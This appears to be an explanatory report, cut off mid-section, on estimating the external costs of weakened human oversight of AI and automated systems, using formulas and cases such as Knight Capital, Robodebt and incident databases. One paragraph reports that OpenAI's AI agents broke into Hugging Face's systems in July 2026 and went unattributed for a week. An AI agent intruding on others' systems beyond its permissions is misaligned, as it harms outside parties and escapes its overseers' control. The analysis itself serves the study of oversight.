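# Estimating the size of external costs from weakened human oversight of AI

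## What the external cost is and what an estimate must contain

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means keeping people able to notice what an automated system does and to step in when it goes wrong. For example, a clerk might approve each payment that a program proposes, or an engineer might read machine-written code before release. These checks take time and add to the wage bill. AI systems can now place orders, change software and settle claims without waiting for anyone, so organisations have a growing reason to drop the checks. An organisation that does so keeps all of the savings but may not bear all of the harm that follows, because some of it falls on customers, suppliers and strangers. The size of that share depends a good deal on what one counts.

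### Human checks and external costs

A human check is a point at which a person can stop, correct or reverse an automated action before or soon after it takes effect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, describes how people drift away from such checks. At first they approve each action, then they monitor a stream of actions, and eventually they only receive a summary afterwards. Approving each action is a check, but monitoring is one only if the monitor can intervene in time, and a summary is one only while somebody can still undo what it describes.

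A reviewer's name on a form is little evidence by itself of effective oversight. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer has no practical capacity for independent judgement. Dismissing such a reviewer removes no protection, so an estimate that counts the dismissal as a loss of protection will be too high.

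The external cost is the part of a loss that falls on people or organisations other than the one that chose to remove the check. The external share is that cost as a fraction of the whole loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a purchasing agent whose orders affect the vendor's order book, a rival's revenue, the manufacturer's cash and perhaps the safety of workers who use the goods. None of these parties agreed to let the agent act. Some of their losses are gains for others, as when a rival loses a sale to another seller, and an estimate of the harm to society has to subtract these transfers.

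### Why organisations keep too few checks

Trout (2026), who works for a company that insures AI risks, gives the example of a fire-resistant house in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. Making a house fire-resistant protects the neighbours too, but the homeowner pays the whole bill, and so spends less on fire safety than everyone on the street together would want. An insurer that covers most of the street captures more of the benefit and has more reason to pay. A firm that pays for reviewers is in the homeowner's position. It will keep only the checks that are worth their price to the firm itself, and drop others that would be worth their price to everybody together.

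The legal scholar Noam Kolt applied this reasoning to AI in a 2024 article on what he calls algorithmic black swans, rare and very damaging events that AI systems cause. His example is a tool that writes computer code, which is more likely to produce buggy code when the code it is given has bugs. The programmer who uses the tool suffers somewhat, but the people who run the finished software suffer most, although they never used the tool. Kolt compares them to people harmed by carbon emissions. They have trouble holding the tool's developer liable, since the programmer who failed to vet the code may be liable instead. Each of them may also lose too little to make a claim worth organising. If the flaw is in widely used software, the total loss may exceed what any one company or insurer could pay.

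Kolt writes about the developer of the tool, while the concern here is the firm that stops reviewing the tool's output. The argument also applies to that firm, though the external share is probably smaller because a software company has contracts with its customers and a reputation to lose. Liability can reduce the share further, but only where someone can trace the harm to an actor. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore treats a record linking decisions to actions as a precondition for any liability rule. A reviewer's sign-off is often part of that record, so removing the review can weaken the victims' claim as well as add to their losses.

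The external share can rise with the size of the loss. Trout points out that a large enough catastrophe leaves a company insolvent and unable to pay the damages it owes. Suppose a firm is liable for 30% of a $500m loss but has only $50m. It owes $150m but pays $50m, so the external share rises from 70% to 90%. An analyst who measures the share on small claims and applies it to disasters will underestimate outsiders' losses.

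*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) gives a model in which even a visibly cautious firm can create an external cost. The firm holds back from the most capable AI for fear of a security breach, but still deploys more of it than would be best for society because outsiders bear part of the loss from a breach.

The cost of checking a result matters as much as the firm's share of the harm. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a working paper on artificial general intelligence, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that this cost will not fall as the cost of automation does. The paper offers a theory but no estimate. In their theory, automating a task becomes cheaper as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost of checking the result equals the reviewer's wage, multiplied by the time it takes to learn whether the result is good, divided by the reviewer's experience. A compiler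 reveals a coding error in milliseconds, whereas a venture-capital investment takes years to prove good or bad. Experts can often foresee the outcome, but they charge for their experience, and checking becomes more expensive if their wages rise faster than their speed. A growing set of tasks is then cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Firms automate these tasks anyway whenever their own expected cost of failure is lower than the cost of checking, and they leave the remaining risk to everyone else.

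How scarce checking is depends on whether machines can do it. Catalini and colleagues allow for AI systems checking other AI systems at a cost falling towards zero, but they assume that a checker built like the system it checks will share its blind spots. They give this penalty a symbol and assume it is large, but don't measure it. If the blind spots overlapped only a little, checking would be much less scarce.

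Their central quantity is the volume of AI labour that is both unverified and out of line with what people intended. It also differs from the external cost because it includes waste that the deploying firm itself pays for. One of their examples is Zillow Offers, a house-buying business that collapsed in 2021 after its pricing model overvalued homes, leaving the company itself with the losses.

### Three components

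Removing human checks can harm outsiders in three ways, and an estimate that covers only one of them should be labelled as such.

The simplest external cost comes from a single error that weakened oversight no longer catches, such as a wrong payment, a wrongly refused claim or faulty code. These errors are frequent and mostly small, and they come closest to being countable.

Harm also comes from correlated errors, which are failures that affect many organisations at once because their systems share a model, a supplier or data. When one firm drops a check, it slightly raises the risk of such a failure, and nearly all of the added risk falls on others.

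The remaining component is slow recovery. People who no longer do or review the work lose the ability to take over when the automated system stops, so the same failure lasts longer and costs more. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) illustrates this with a numerical model of an organisation that uses an automated checker alongside its staff. With the most informative checker, the organisation detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but its staff get no routine practice and it detects only 21.5% when the checker first fails. With the least informative checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. These figures come from chosen parameters, not from observations of an actual firm. The model also links slow recovery to the share of harm that falls on others. If the checker is interrupted 20% of the time, an organisation must bear at least 6.1% of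 the harm itself before it invests in human skill, or 3.4% if the interruptions are persistent.

Part of this slow-recovery cost falls on firms that never removed a check. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026) describes professional expertise as a shared pool that every employer hires from and relies on in a crisis, though each has a reason to leave the training to others. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) makes a similar point formally: if AI use erodes human capacity, and private decision-makers give the future value of that capacity less weight than society does, they will adopt more AI than is socially best. This result follows almost directly from the assumption about weights, and it establishes the direction of the error but not its size.

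*Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026), a preliminary theory paper, divides the external cost in a similar way. It distinguishes a systemic-risk externality, which arises from common failures, from the loss of society's capacity to verify. It also lists an arms-race externality, in which one firm's use of AI raises the output that its competitors must match, but this is better understood as a reason why firms drop checks than as a further kind of harm. The components overlap in practice. A common failure that lasts longer because nobody can take over belongs to both the systemic-risk and lost-capacity components, and an estimate must count it only once.

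### The arithmetic for single errors

For single errors there is an accounting identity:

*external cost = extra errors that escape × harm per error × external share*

The number of extra errors equals the number of decisions, times the fraction that are wrong, times the catch rate, which is the probability that a human check stops an error that reaches it. For example, a hypothetical firm's AI system makes one million decisions a year, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are wrong. Reviewers who cost $2m a year catch 80% of these errors. Each uncaught error causes $5,000 of harm, and the firm bears 30% of it.

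| Per year | With reviewers | Without reviewers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that escape | 200 | 1,000 | +800 |
| Total harm | $1.0m | $5.0m | +$4.0m |
| Harm to the firm (30%) | $0.3m | $1.5m | +$1.2m |
| Harm to others (70%) | $0.7m | $3.5m | +$2.8m |
| Cost of reviewers | $2.0m | $0 | −$2.0m |
| Firm's harm plus reviewers | $2.3m | $1.5m | −$0.8m |
| Society's harm plus reviewers | $3.0m | $5.0m | +$2.0m |

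Dropping the reviewers makes the firm $0.8m better off and society $2.0m worse off. The external cost is $2.8m, which is larger than society's loss because the firm's gain offsets part of it. The two figures are easy to confuse when a source reports only one of them. The reviewers cost $2.0m, half of the $4.0m harm, so the firm would keep them voluntarily only if it bore at least half of that harm.

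The identity gives an accurate result only if its inputs are accurate, and the catch rate is especially open to doubt. Suppose the reviewers have come to approve almost everything and catch only 20% of errors. Dropping them then lets through 200 extra errors, which do $1.0m of harm, $0.7m of it to others. Society saves $2.0m in wages, for a net gain of $1.0m. If the catch rate were above 40%, dropping the reviewers would be a net loss.

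### Gross and net, total and marginal

The $4.0m above is a gross cost. It counts only the harm that the missing check lets through, and leaves out the human errors that automation removes. Suppose that before the firm bought its AI system, staff made the same million decisions with nobody reviewing them and got 0.3% wrong, which meant 3,000 errors and $15m of harm. The unchecked AI system does $5m of harm, so the whole change reduces harm by $10m, and most of that benefit goes to outsiders. Dropping the reviewers still adds $4.0m, which is relevant to whether the firm should keep the check, while the net figure is relevant to whether it should automate.

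*Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) makes both comparisons in one model. The arrangement that would be best for society costs about $8,500. The arrangement that is best for the platform costs about $10,100, some $1,600 more, because the platform shifts part of the risk onto physicians. Even with this distortion, AI-assisted consultation costs 46% less than using physicians alone.

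The total cost is the cost of removing every check, and the marginal cost is the cost of removing one more. Suppose the invented firm can tell in advance which tenth of its decisions is riskiest, and that this tenth contains 70% of the errors. Reviewing those 100,000 decisions costs $0.2m and prevents $2.8m of harm. Reviewing the other 900,000 costs $1.8m and prevents only $1.2m, even though the full review prevents more harm than it costs. If the firm stops reviewing the safer decisions, outsiders bear an extra $0.84m, but society as a whole gains $0.6m. A positive external cost is therefore not enough to justify keeping a check, though it may well mean that somebody deserves compensation.

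The first checks may not be the most valuable, either. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) reports a simulation in which shoppers sometimes ignore an AI agent's recommendation and pick the best product themselves. With no overrides, the joint harm from the platform and its sellers is 37.1% on the paper's measure. It falls to 33.7% when shoppers override one recommendation in ten, and to 15.1% when they override half. Multiplying the effect of the first tenth by five would give a fall of 17 percentage points, but the simulated fall is 22.

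### The counterfactual

Each of these figures is the difference between what happens without the check and what would have happened had the organisation kept it. For a real firm, nobody observes the second outcome, called the counterfactual. In the simulation, the researchers could set the override rate to zero and run the market again. After a real accident, an investigator has to judge what a reviewer would have seen, how much time there was, and whether the reviewer had the power to act.

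For a past loss, the attributable share is the estimated fraction that the missing check would have prevented. If a failure costs $10m, a check would have prevented 60% of it, and 70% of it fell on outsiders, then the external cost of the missing check is $4.2m (assuming that the preventable part fell on outsiders in the same proportion as the rest). Reporting the whole $10m would more than double the figure.

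### Averages and bad years

The identity gives the expected loss, which is the average of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities. This average describes losses from single errors well. If the invented firm's errors are independent, the number of extra escapes will usually be within about 60 of 800, so losses will be similar from year to year. Common failures and slow recoveries cause little loss in most years but occasionally a very large one, so describing them requires two further measures.

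A tail quantile, known in finance as value at risk, is a loss exceeded only with a stated small probability, such as 1 in 20 or 1 in 1,000. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst stated fraction of cases. Suppose a year has 100 equally likely outcomes, with a loss of $1m in 90 of them, $20m in nine and $500m in one. The expected loss is $7.7m. The 1-in-20 tail quantile is $20m, because ten outcomes exceed $1m, which is more than the five allowed, and only one exceeds $20m. The worst 5% of cases are the $500m outcome and four of the $20m outcomes, so the expected shortfall is their average, $116m.

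If the worst outcome costs $5,000m instead, the expected loss rises to $52.7m and the expected shortfall to $1,016m, while the tail quantile stays at $20m. A firm that manages its risk by the quantile alone would notice no change. Its own records would probably not help, since there is a 90% chance that ten years of them contain no such outcome. When a loss distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very large losses are common enough to make up much of the total, an average from ordinary years will usually be too low.

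## Case reports: past failures traced to a missing check

The most direct way to estimate the external cost is to take a failure that has already happened and work backwards from the damage. A regulator, a court or a public inquiry has often gathered the facts. Investigators mostly want to know who was at fault, however, and they seldom work out how much of the loss the missing check would have prevented, or how much of that part fell on outsiders. An analyst has to do this afterwards, in four steps:

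1. Total the loss to everybody, leaving out transfers and counting each dollar once.
2. Estimate the attributable share.
3. Estimate the external share.
4. Ask how often such events occur.

Multiplying the results of the first three steps gives the external cost of one event. Multiplying that by the yearly frequency gives the expected cost per year. The $10m failure described earlier had an external cost of $4.2m. If a similar firm has such a failure once every twenty years on average, the expected external cost is $210,000 a year.

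Each step is harder than the last. Documents usually exist for the total, but estimating the attributable share requires a judgement about what would have happened with the check in place. Estimating the frequency requires a count of all the organisations that ran the same risk, including those that came to no harm, and nobody investigates those.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. It used an automated order router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. On 1 August 2012, the router ran out of control for about 45 minutes. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

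The router had 212 customer orders to fill. It sent out millions, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5bn of shares that it did not want and a commitment to deliver about $3.15bn of shares that it did not have. It lost over $460m on these positions, or about $10m for each minute of the malfunction. (Many accounts give the loss as $440m.)

Knight was replacing disused code, called Power Peg, with new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme, and it reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. When orders arrived on 1 August, the switch started Power Peg on that server. Power Peg had once counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was full, but Knight had moved the counting function in 2005 without retesting the code, so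 the server kept sending orders even after an order was full.

The SEC found several checks missing, some human and some automatic. No second technician reviewed the installation, and no written procedure at Knight required it. An internal system began e-mailing staff at 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30. It sent 97 e-mails naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. No control compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2m limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading.

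Senior staff noticed a large position building up at the opening, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so the technology team tried to repair the router while it was still trading. The team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

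The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server and averted the whole event. The share of the loss attributable to the missing human check could therefore be as high as 100%, depending on how often a reviewer would catch such a mistake. A second technician who catches it nine times in ten would have prevented an expected $414m of the loss, and one who catches it half the time would have prevented an expected $230m. The SEC's order contains no evidence about which rate is more realistic.

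A check at a later point gives a different answer. Somebody who read the first e-mail and understood it would have had 89 minutes to act, and could again have prevented everything. Somebody with clear authority to disconnect the router could have prevented only the losses still to come. If Knight lost money at a steady rate, a stop after ten minutes would have saved 78% of the total, or about $358m. (The rate was probably not steady, so this is only a rough guide.)

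An analyst cannot add these savings together, because each check could have prevented most of the loss by itself. Crediting each with its full effect would put the total savings at more than twice what Knight lost. An automatic limit on the firm's total position could also have done the same job without anyone's attention, and in a failure that cost $10m a minute it would have acted sooner than any person. Much of the loss that seems attributable to a missing reviewer is therefore just as attributable to a missing limit. A human check is worth less when a cheap automatic substitute exists, even if the lack of a human check contributed to the harm.

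The external share of the cost is smaller than one might expect, because Knight itself lost the $460m. Its orders did disturb other people's trading. In 75 stocks they made up more than 20% of the volume and contributed to price moves of over 5%. In 37 of these, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of the volume. But the SEC noted that some traders got worse prices and others got better ones. A trading loss is also mostly a gain for whoever took the other side, so outsiders as a group probably came out ahead. Some individuals certainly did not, such as an investor who bought at an inflated price from a seller other than Knight. Their losses are an external cost, but the SEC's order gives no total for them.

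Knight's penalty can't be used in place of that total, because it was for breaking a 2010 rule on brokers' access to markets and didn't measure the harm to other traders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12m, about 2.6% of Knight's own loss, in the agency's first case under the rule.

The actual losses may also understate the risk to others. Knight had serious capital problems after the event, and its parent company merged with another trading firm in 2013. If Knight had failed that morning with over $6bn of unwanted positions open, its customers and trading partners might have lost a good deal. The expected external cost could therefore have been substantial, even though the actual external cost was almost nothing.

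Knight had a smaller failure ten months earlier. In October 2011, one of its trading desks was still using data from a weekend test when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5m. Knight corrected that system, but the SEC criticised it for not asking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. An analyst who had used the 2011 loss to predict the next one would have underestimated it by a factor of about sixty. Two failures at one firm also don't show how often such failures happen at brokers in general.

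### Robodebt, 2015–2019

Knight mostly lost its own money, whereas in Australia's Robodebt scheme the government's errors cost welfare recipients money until courts and lawyers intervened. The scheme applied a fixed rule and was not strictly an AI system, as IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* points out. It is still one of the largest documented cases of an organisation replacing human verification with automated decisions.

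Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the official inquiry's overview, which describes how Australia's welfare department checked recipients' income before and after Robodebt. The department had long compared the income that recipients declared with the income that their employers reported to the tax office. Before 2015, a mismatch only started an inquiry. Officers took about 20,000 of the most suspicious files each year, looked for an explanation, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to supply payment details. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to explain the mismatch, usually online and sometimes for work done five years earlier. If no acceptable explanation arrived, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the employment period the employer had stated, often a whole year, and calculated a debt from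 the result.

Averaging produces false debts whenever income is uneven. For example, a woman might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, and earn nothing and claim benefit for the other half. Averaging her A$13,000 over 26 fortnights gives A$500 in each, so she appears to have had undeclared income in every fortnight she claimed. The law based entitlement on what she actually earned each fortnight, so she would have owed nothing.

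After September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, as many cases as its officers had previously reviewed in a year. By its own count, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people by late January 2017, 76% of those in the online version of the scheme.

*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest settlement, gives most of the figures needed for a total. It reports that about 433,000 people were wrongly accused of owing money, 381,000 of whom paid some of it. The cost of running the scheme comes from *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, in which Shorten read out the figure from the Royal Commission's report.

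| Item | A$m | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful debts | 1,763 | Claims on recipients, many never collected |
| Part that the government collected | 751 | A transfer, since refunded |
| Running, suspending and winding back the scheme | 971 | Resources used up |
| 2021 settlement | 112 | Mainly a payment for harm |
| 2026 settlement: compensation (maximum) | 475 | Mainly a payment for harm |
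| 2026 settlement: legal and administrative costs (maximum) | 73.5 | Resources used up |

The whole column adds up to A$4.1bn, but much of that is money nobody ultimately lost. Recipients paid the state A$751m and were refunded, and the remaining A$1.0bn of false debts was never paid. Going without the money for years and living under the threat of collection did harm people, but the settlements are meant to compensate for that. If the settlement payments are used as a rough measure of the harm, the total is A$971m plus A$661m, or about A$1.6bn.

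Press totals can be much higher. According to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026), the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4bn. The false debts and the two settlements add up to A$2.42bn. If that is how the figure was calculated, A$1.0bn of it is money the government never received and had no right to. AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* likewise gives A$1.2bn for the earlier settlement, which the court puts at about A$112m. The larger number presumably includes refunds and cancelled debts.

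The A$1.6bn probably still understates the harm. A settlement is a compromise that reflects each side's chances in court. Only about 125,000 claimants registered, although 433,000 people had false debts. Most will choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment, which caps compensation for psychiatric illness at A$50,000. A litigation funder takes A$35m of the compensation, and any money left over returns to the government. The settlement compensates some bereaved relatives for psychiatric illness, but it does not put a value on the lives of the people who died. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) records that the mothers of two young men who killed themselves gave evidence, that the Commission knew of another death apparently linked to a notice, and that it was confident there were more.

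The share of the cost attributable to the missing check depends on which check we imagine the department keeping. A lawyer whom IDM quotes summed up the Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". If that human is an officer who makes the old inquiries, the share is close to 100%. An officer who had obtained payslips from the employer would not have needed an average, and the limited number of officers would have kept the number of cases down.

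The record suggests that a human check would not have prevented the error if it meant only that a person handled the file. The department ran a staff-operated version from July 2015, before the online system was ready, and staff also raised debts by averaging when recipients did not respond. In 2017 the responsible minister added a manual step before the system could calculate an averaged debt. According to the Attorney-General's Department summary, 52% to 66% of debt calculations over the following financial years used averaging. Staff who must apply an unlawful rule will apply it, however carefully they work. One compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, saw the problem and reported it to her superiors several times, without result. Because she had no power to stop the error, she was not a human check in the sense used here.

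Someone with power could also have stopped the scheme partway through. The Royal Commission found that its unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017. If 99,404 people had averaged debts by then, stopping the scheme would have spared up to 77% of the 433,000 who eventually had them. The true proportion is somewhat lower because the earlier count leaves out the staff-operated version.

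The external share depends on the date and on where the organisation's boundary is drawn. Before any compensation, recipients bore the harm that the settlements later valued at A$587m, or 36% of the A$1.6bn. The government then agreed to pay for that harm, which reduces the external share of the cash cost to almost nothing, though some recipients will wait until July 2028 for their money. If the organisation is the department rather than the whole state, taxpayers also count as outsiders, and the share is close to 100% throughout. None of these answers is wrong, but an estimate is of little use without a stated boundary.

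Robodebt also does not fit the economic argument that organisations drop checks because they profit from doing so. AAP reports that the government spent A$971m on the scheme and saved A$406m, having expected to save A$4.7bn. On those figures, the scheme lost A$565m before compensation. Liability for all of the harm would have changed the government's decision only if it had also foreseen the harm, and it had overestimated even its own savings more than tenfold.

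It is hard to say what would count as a frequency here. The scheme produced hundreds of thousands of false debts, averaging about A$4,100 per person, but they all came from a single rule within one organisation. Because the errors are correlated, they amount to one observation for predicting the next scheme.

### Two recent cases without a usable total

The cases closest to present-day AI have the poorest figures. In December 2025 Amazon had a 13-hour interruption involving an AI coding tool, and by March 2026 its retail business had also had outages. Press accounts linked the incidents to AI. Amazon denied that AI was the cause, although it added reviews afterwards.

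Settling the dispute over whether a person or the tool made the decisive mistake would not reveal what share of the harm is attributable to the missing check, because a second person might have either caught or approved the mistake in both cases. The new reviews do not reveal that share either. They suggest that Amazon came to think additional checking was worthwhile, or perhaps that it wanted to reassure customers, but either could be true even if the lack of a review did not cause the earlier outage.

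To convert the 13-hour duration into a loss, an analyst would have to know which customers depended on the service, what an hour without it cost them and how much of their work they could make up later. In the retail outages, part of Amazon's lost revenue went to other shops or was only postponed to the next day. Merchants who sell through its site bear some of the remainder, and that part is external. The relevant outage rate is per software change, and Amazon makes a great many changes, so several outages in about four months is not necessarily a high rate.

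Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face had noticed by 16 July, when it disclosed the intrusion. According to the incident report OpenAI published in August, OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. Any cost to Hugging Face was wholly external, because it had no part in deciding how OpenAI supervised its agents. There appears to be no published figure for that cost.

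### The 2007–09 financial crisis

Estimates of the total cost of a very large event can vary widely even when the facts are not in dispute. The financial crisis of 2007–09 is an example. It was not a failure to check automated decisions, so it can't show how much of a loss to attribute to a missing human check, but economists have tried hard to estimate its cost. Haldane (2010), then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, gives several estimates in his speech *The $100 Billion Question*.

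The narrowest measure of the cost counts only what governments lost by rescuing banks. In the text reprinted by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2010), this loss is about $100bn for the United States, less than 1% of a year's output, and may be less than £20bn for the United Kingdom.

A wider measure counts lost output. Haldane estimated that in 2009 alone, world output was about 6.5% ($4tn) lower than it would have been without the crisis, and UK output about 10% (£140bn) lower.

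The total depends on how long the gap lasts. Haldane calculated it assuming that 100%, 50% or 25% of the 2009 loss was permanent. The Independent's *Credit crisis cost the nation £7trn, says Bank of England* reports the resulting range as $60tn to $200tn for the world and £1.8tn to £7.4tn for the UK. Haldane's later speech, *The Contribution of the Financial Sector*, expresses the global range as one to five times annual world output.

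A standard formula shows why the range is so wide. If output stays below its old path by a constant percentage for ever, the yearly loss grows along with the economy, and the value today of all the future losses is

*present value = first year's loss × permanent fraction ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)*

The discount rate is the percentage by which a loss counts for less with each year it lies in the future. The total is proportional to the permanent fraction, so raising that fraction from 25% to 100% quadruples the total. The top of the UK range is about 4.1 times the bottom, and the top of the global range is about 3.3 times the bottom, so varying the permanent fraction alone is enough to produce spreads of roughly this size.

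The top of the global range is fifty times the 2009 loss, which corresponds to a discount rate about two percentage points above the growth rate. If the gap were three points, the same permanent loss would have a present value of $133tn, and if it were one point, $400tn. In 2010 nobody could observe what fraction of the loss would be permanent, and the discount rate depends partly on how much one values the future. Any estimate for an AI failure large enough to reduce a country's output would require both numbers.

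According to the official summary of Haldane's speech, the direct fiscal cost probably underestimates the crisis's effect on the economy, while lost output might significantly overstate the cost attributable to banks. The external share of the lost output must be high, because most of an economy's output belongs to people who made no decisions in a bank.

Haldane assumed one systemic crisis every 20 years. Spreading the costs over that interval gives $5bn a year for the American rescue and between $3tn and $10tn a year for lost world output. The results differ in geographical scope and method, but most of the gap comes from the choice of which costs to count.

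### The cases side by side

| Case | Total loss | Attributable share | External share | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Over $460m | Up to 100% for a double-check; about 78% for a stop after ten minutes | Probably below zero once other traders' gains count; some individuals lost | Two failures at one firm in ten months, the earlier one costing $7.5m |
| Robodebt | About A$1.6bn, probably an underestimate | Near 100% for the old inquiries; little for a token manual step; up to 77% for a halt in early 2017 | 36% before compensation; almost nothing or almost everything on other boundaries | One scheme lasting four years |
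| Amazon | No usable figure | Unknown; cause in dispute | Unknown; includes merchants' losses | Several outages in about four months |
| Hugging Face | No figure apparently published | Unknown | 100% of Hugging Face's own loss | One event |
| Financial crisis | $60tn to $200tn | Not applicable | High | Assumed to be one in 20 years |

Only the Knight Capital and Robodebt cases allow even a rough calculation, and the external share of the costs differs between them. Neither case involved decisions by an AI system like today's.

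### How the selection of cases distorts the estimate

Analysts know about Knight Capital because it lost $460m. If a thousand firms dropped the same check, and ten lost $50m each while the rest lost nothing, the average loss would be $0.5m per firm. Someone who read only the ten investigations would put the average at $50m, a hundred times too high. Adding more such cases would not correct the estimate, since each would be in the sample only because the firm lost money.

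Successful checks are also missing from the record. If a second technician at another broker noticed an unfinished installation and completed it in five minutes, no regulator would write an order about it. Case reports therefore contain failures that happened without a check and failures that got past one, but hardly any that a check prevented, so an analyst cannot calculate a catch rate from them. This omission hides much of the benefit of the checks firms have kept, while the selection of disasters exaggerates the average cost of dropping one. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

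The attributable shares also partly reflect hindsight. Once investigators know that one server lacked the new code, they can easily imagine a colleague who looks at that server, but the real colleague would have been reviewing one routine update among many. Knight's records suggest that such a review could have missed the problem. In March 2012 its chief executive had to certify that the firm's controls complied with the SEC's rule, but he signed a document stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply and did not notice the difference. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements in a report with a similar mistake. Knight's compliance department had assessed the firm's controls in 2011 and found them adequate, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

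More independent reviewers did no better with Robodebt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, examined the scheme in 2017 and concluded that its rules accurately reflected the law. According to the overview, reprinted by Tasmanian Times, officials had given him a misleading explanation of earlier legal advice. Members of an appeals tribunal did set aside some averaged debts, but the department corrected those cases individually and went on averaging. A catch rate near 100% is therefore a poor assumption for either case. At the 20% rate of the inattentive reviewers in the earlier example, the loss attributable to Knight's missing double-check falls from $460m to $92m.

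An analyst who cannot establish how often a failure happens can instead calculate how often it would have to happen for the check to be worth its cost. If a broker's double-checks cost $1m a year and catch half of such mistakes, they pay for themselves when a $460m failure would otherwise occur more than once in about 230 years. Knight had good reason to think its own risk was higher than that, having lost $7.5m to an automated system the previous autumn. The threshold for society is different because most of Knight's loss was somebody else's gain. If only a tenth of it was a loss to society as a whole, the same double-checks are worth their cost to society only when such a failure would otherwise occur more than once in about 23 years.

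## Incident records, insurance claims and company surveys

Case reports can't show how often failures happen, so researchers, insurers and consultants have tried to compile totals across many events. The dollar totals range from about $100m to $4.3bn, but none is an estimate of the external cost.

### Incident databases

Many counts of AI failures start from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that anyone can submit a report to. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* reports that the database's editors define an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which "an AI system is implicated". An entry therefore need not involve proven harm or financial loss.

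The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research project, uses a language model to sort the database's reports by cause, type of harm and severity. *Reported AI losses understate the true risk* (2026), by the insurer Allianz Commercial, cites the project's counts of 179 incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025, a rise of 153% in two years.

Much of this growth has little to do with firms dropping human checks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *incident timeline* shows that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of the reports. The share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness, the category closest to uncaught machine error, has been falling. The number of such incidents may still have risen, because the total grew so much between 2023 and 2025 that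 the share would have had to drop by more than 60% for the number to fall. Some of the frauds got past a human check. AI Central's *The coverage gap* mentions the engineering firm Arup, which lost £20m when employees approved a transfer during a video call with faked versions of their colleagues.

Weighting the incidents by severity would bring the count closer to an estimate of losses, but people don't agree on severity. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Ten incidents is a small sample, but the result gives little reason to trust a severity-weighted total.

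### The missing denominator

Calculating an incident rate requires the number of decisions that AI systems made, which nobody has. The 153% rise in incidents from 2023 to 2025 would mean 16% fewer incidents per decision if AI systems made three times as many decisions in 2025 as in 2023, but 27% more if they made only twice as many. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes using proxies to estimate usage in each field, and Google search trends to separate changes in risk from changes in public attention.

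The database depends on the press and on volunteers, so the number of incidents it records varies with attention to AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that people report more incidents when AI is in the news, and that journalists may lose interest in individual failures as the technology becomes routine. The first bias raises the count and the second would lower it, and their net effect is unknown.

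The measured growth rate also depends on the database. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* summarises a study by the insurance economist Martin Eling, who compared four databases of incidents and lawsuits and found annual growth rates from 29.7% to 62.2%. Over two years, a count would grow 1.7-fold at the slowest rate and 2.6-fold at the fastest. Eling warns that the figures partly reflect reporting habits, wider adoption and changes in what the databases cover, and that they are not actuarial estimates of loss.

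The databases also differ in what counts as one entry. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a catalogue of AI agent failures in which a whole malware campaign is one record, however many victims it had. The catalogue samples public disclosures rather than running systems, and people seldom disclose that a control worked, so it lacks successful checks, as case reports do.

*A pragmatic classification framework* argues that even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, because so many incidents go unreported. That may be right for harm from AI in general, but it does not apply to harm from missing checks, because the entries include near misses, unproven allegations and deliberate misuse.

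### Whether a human check was present

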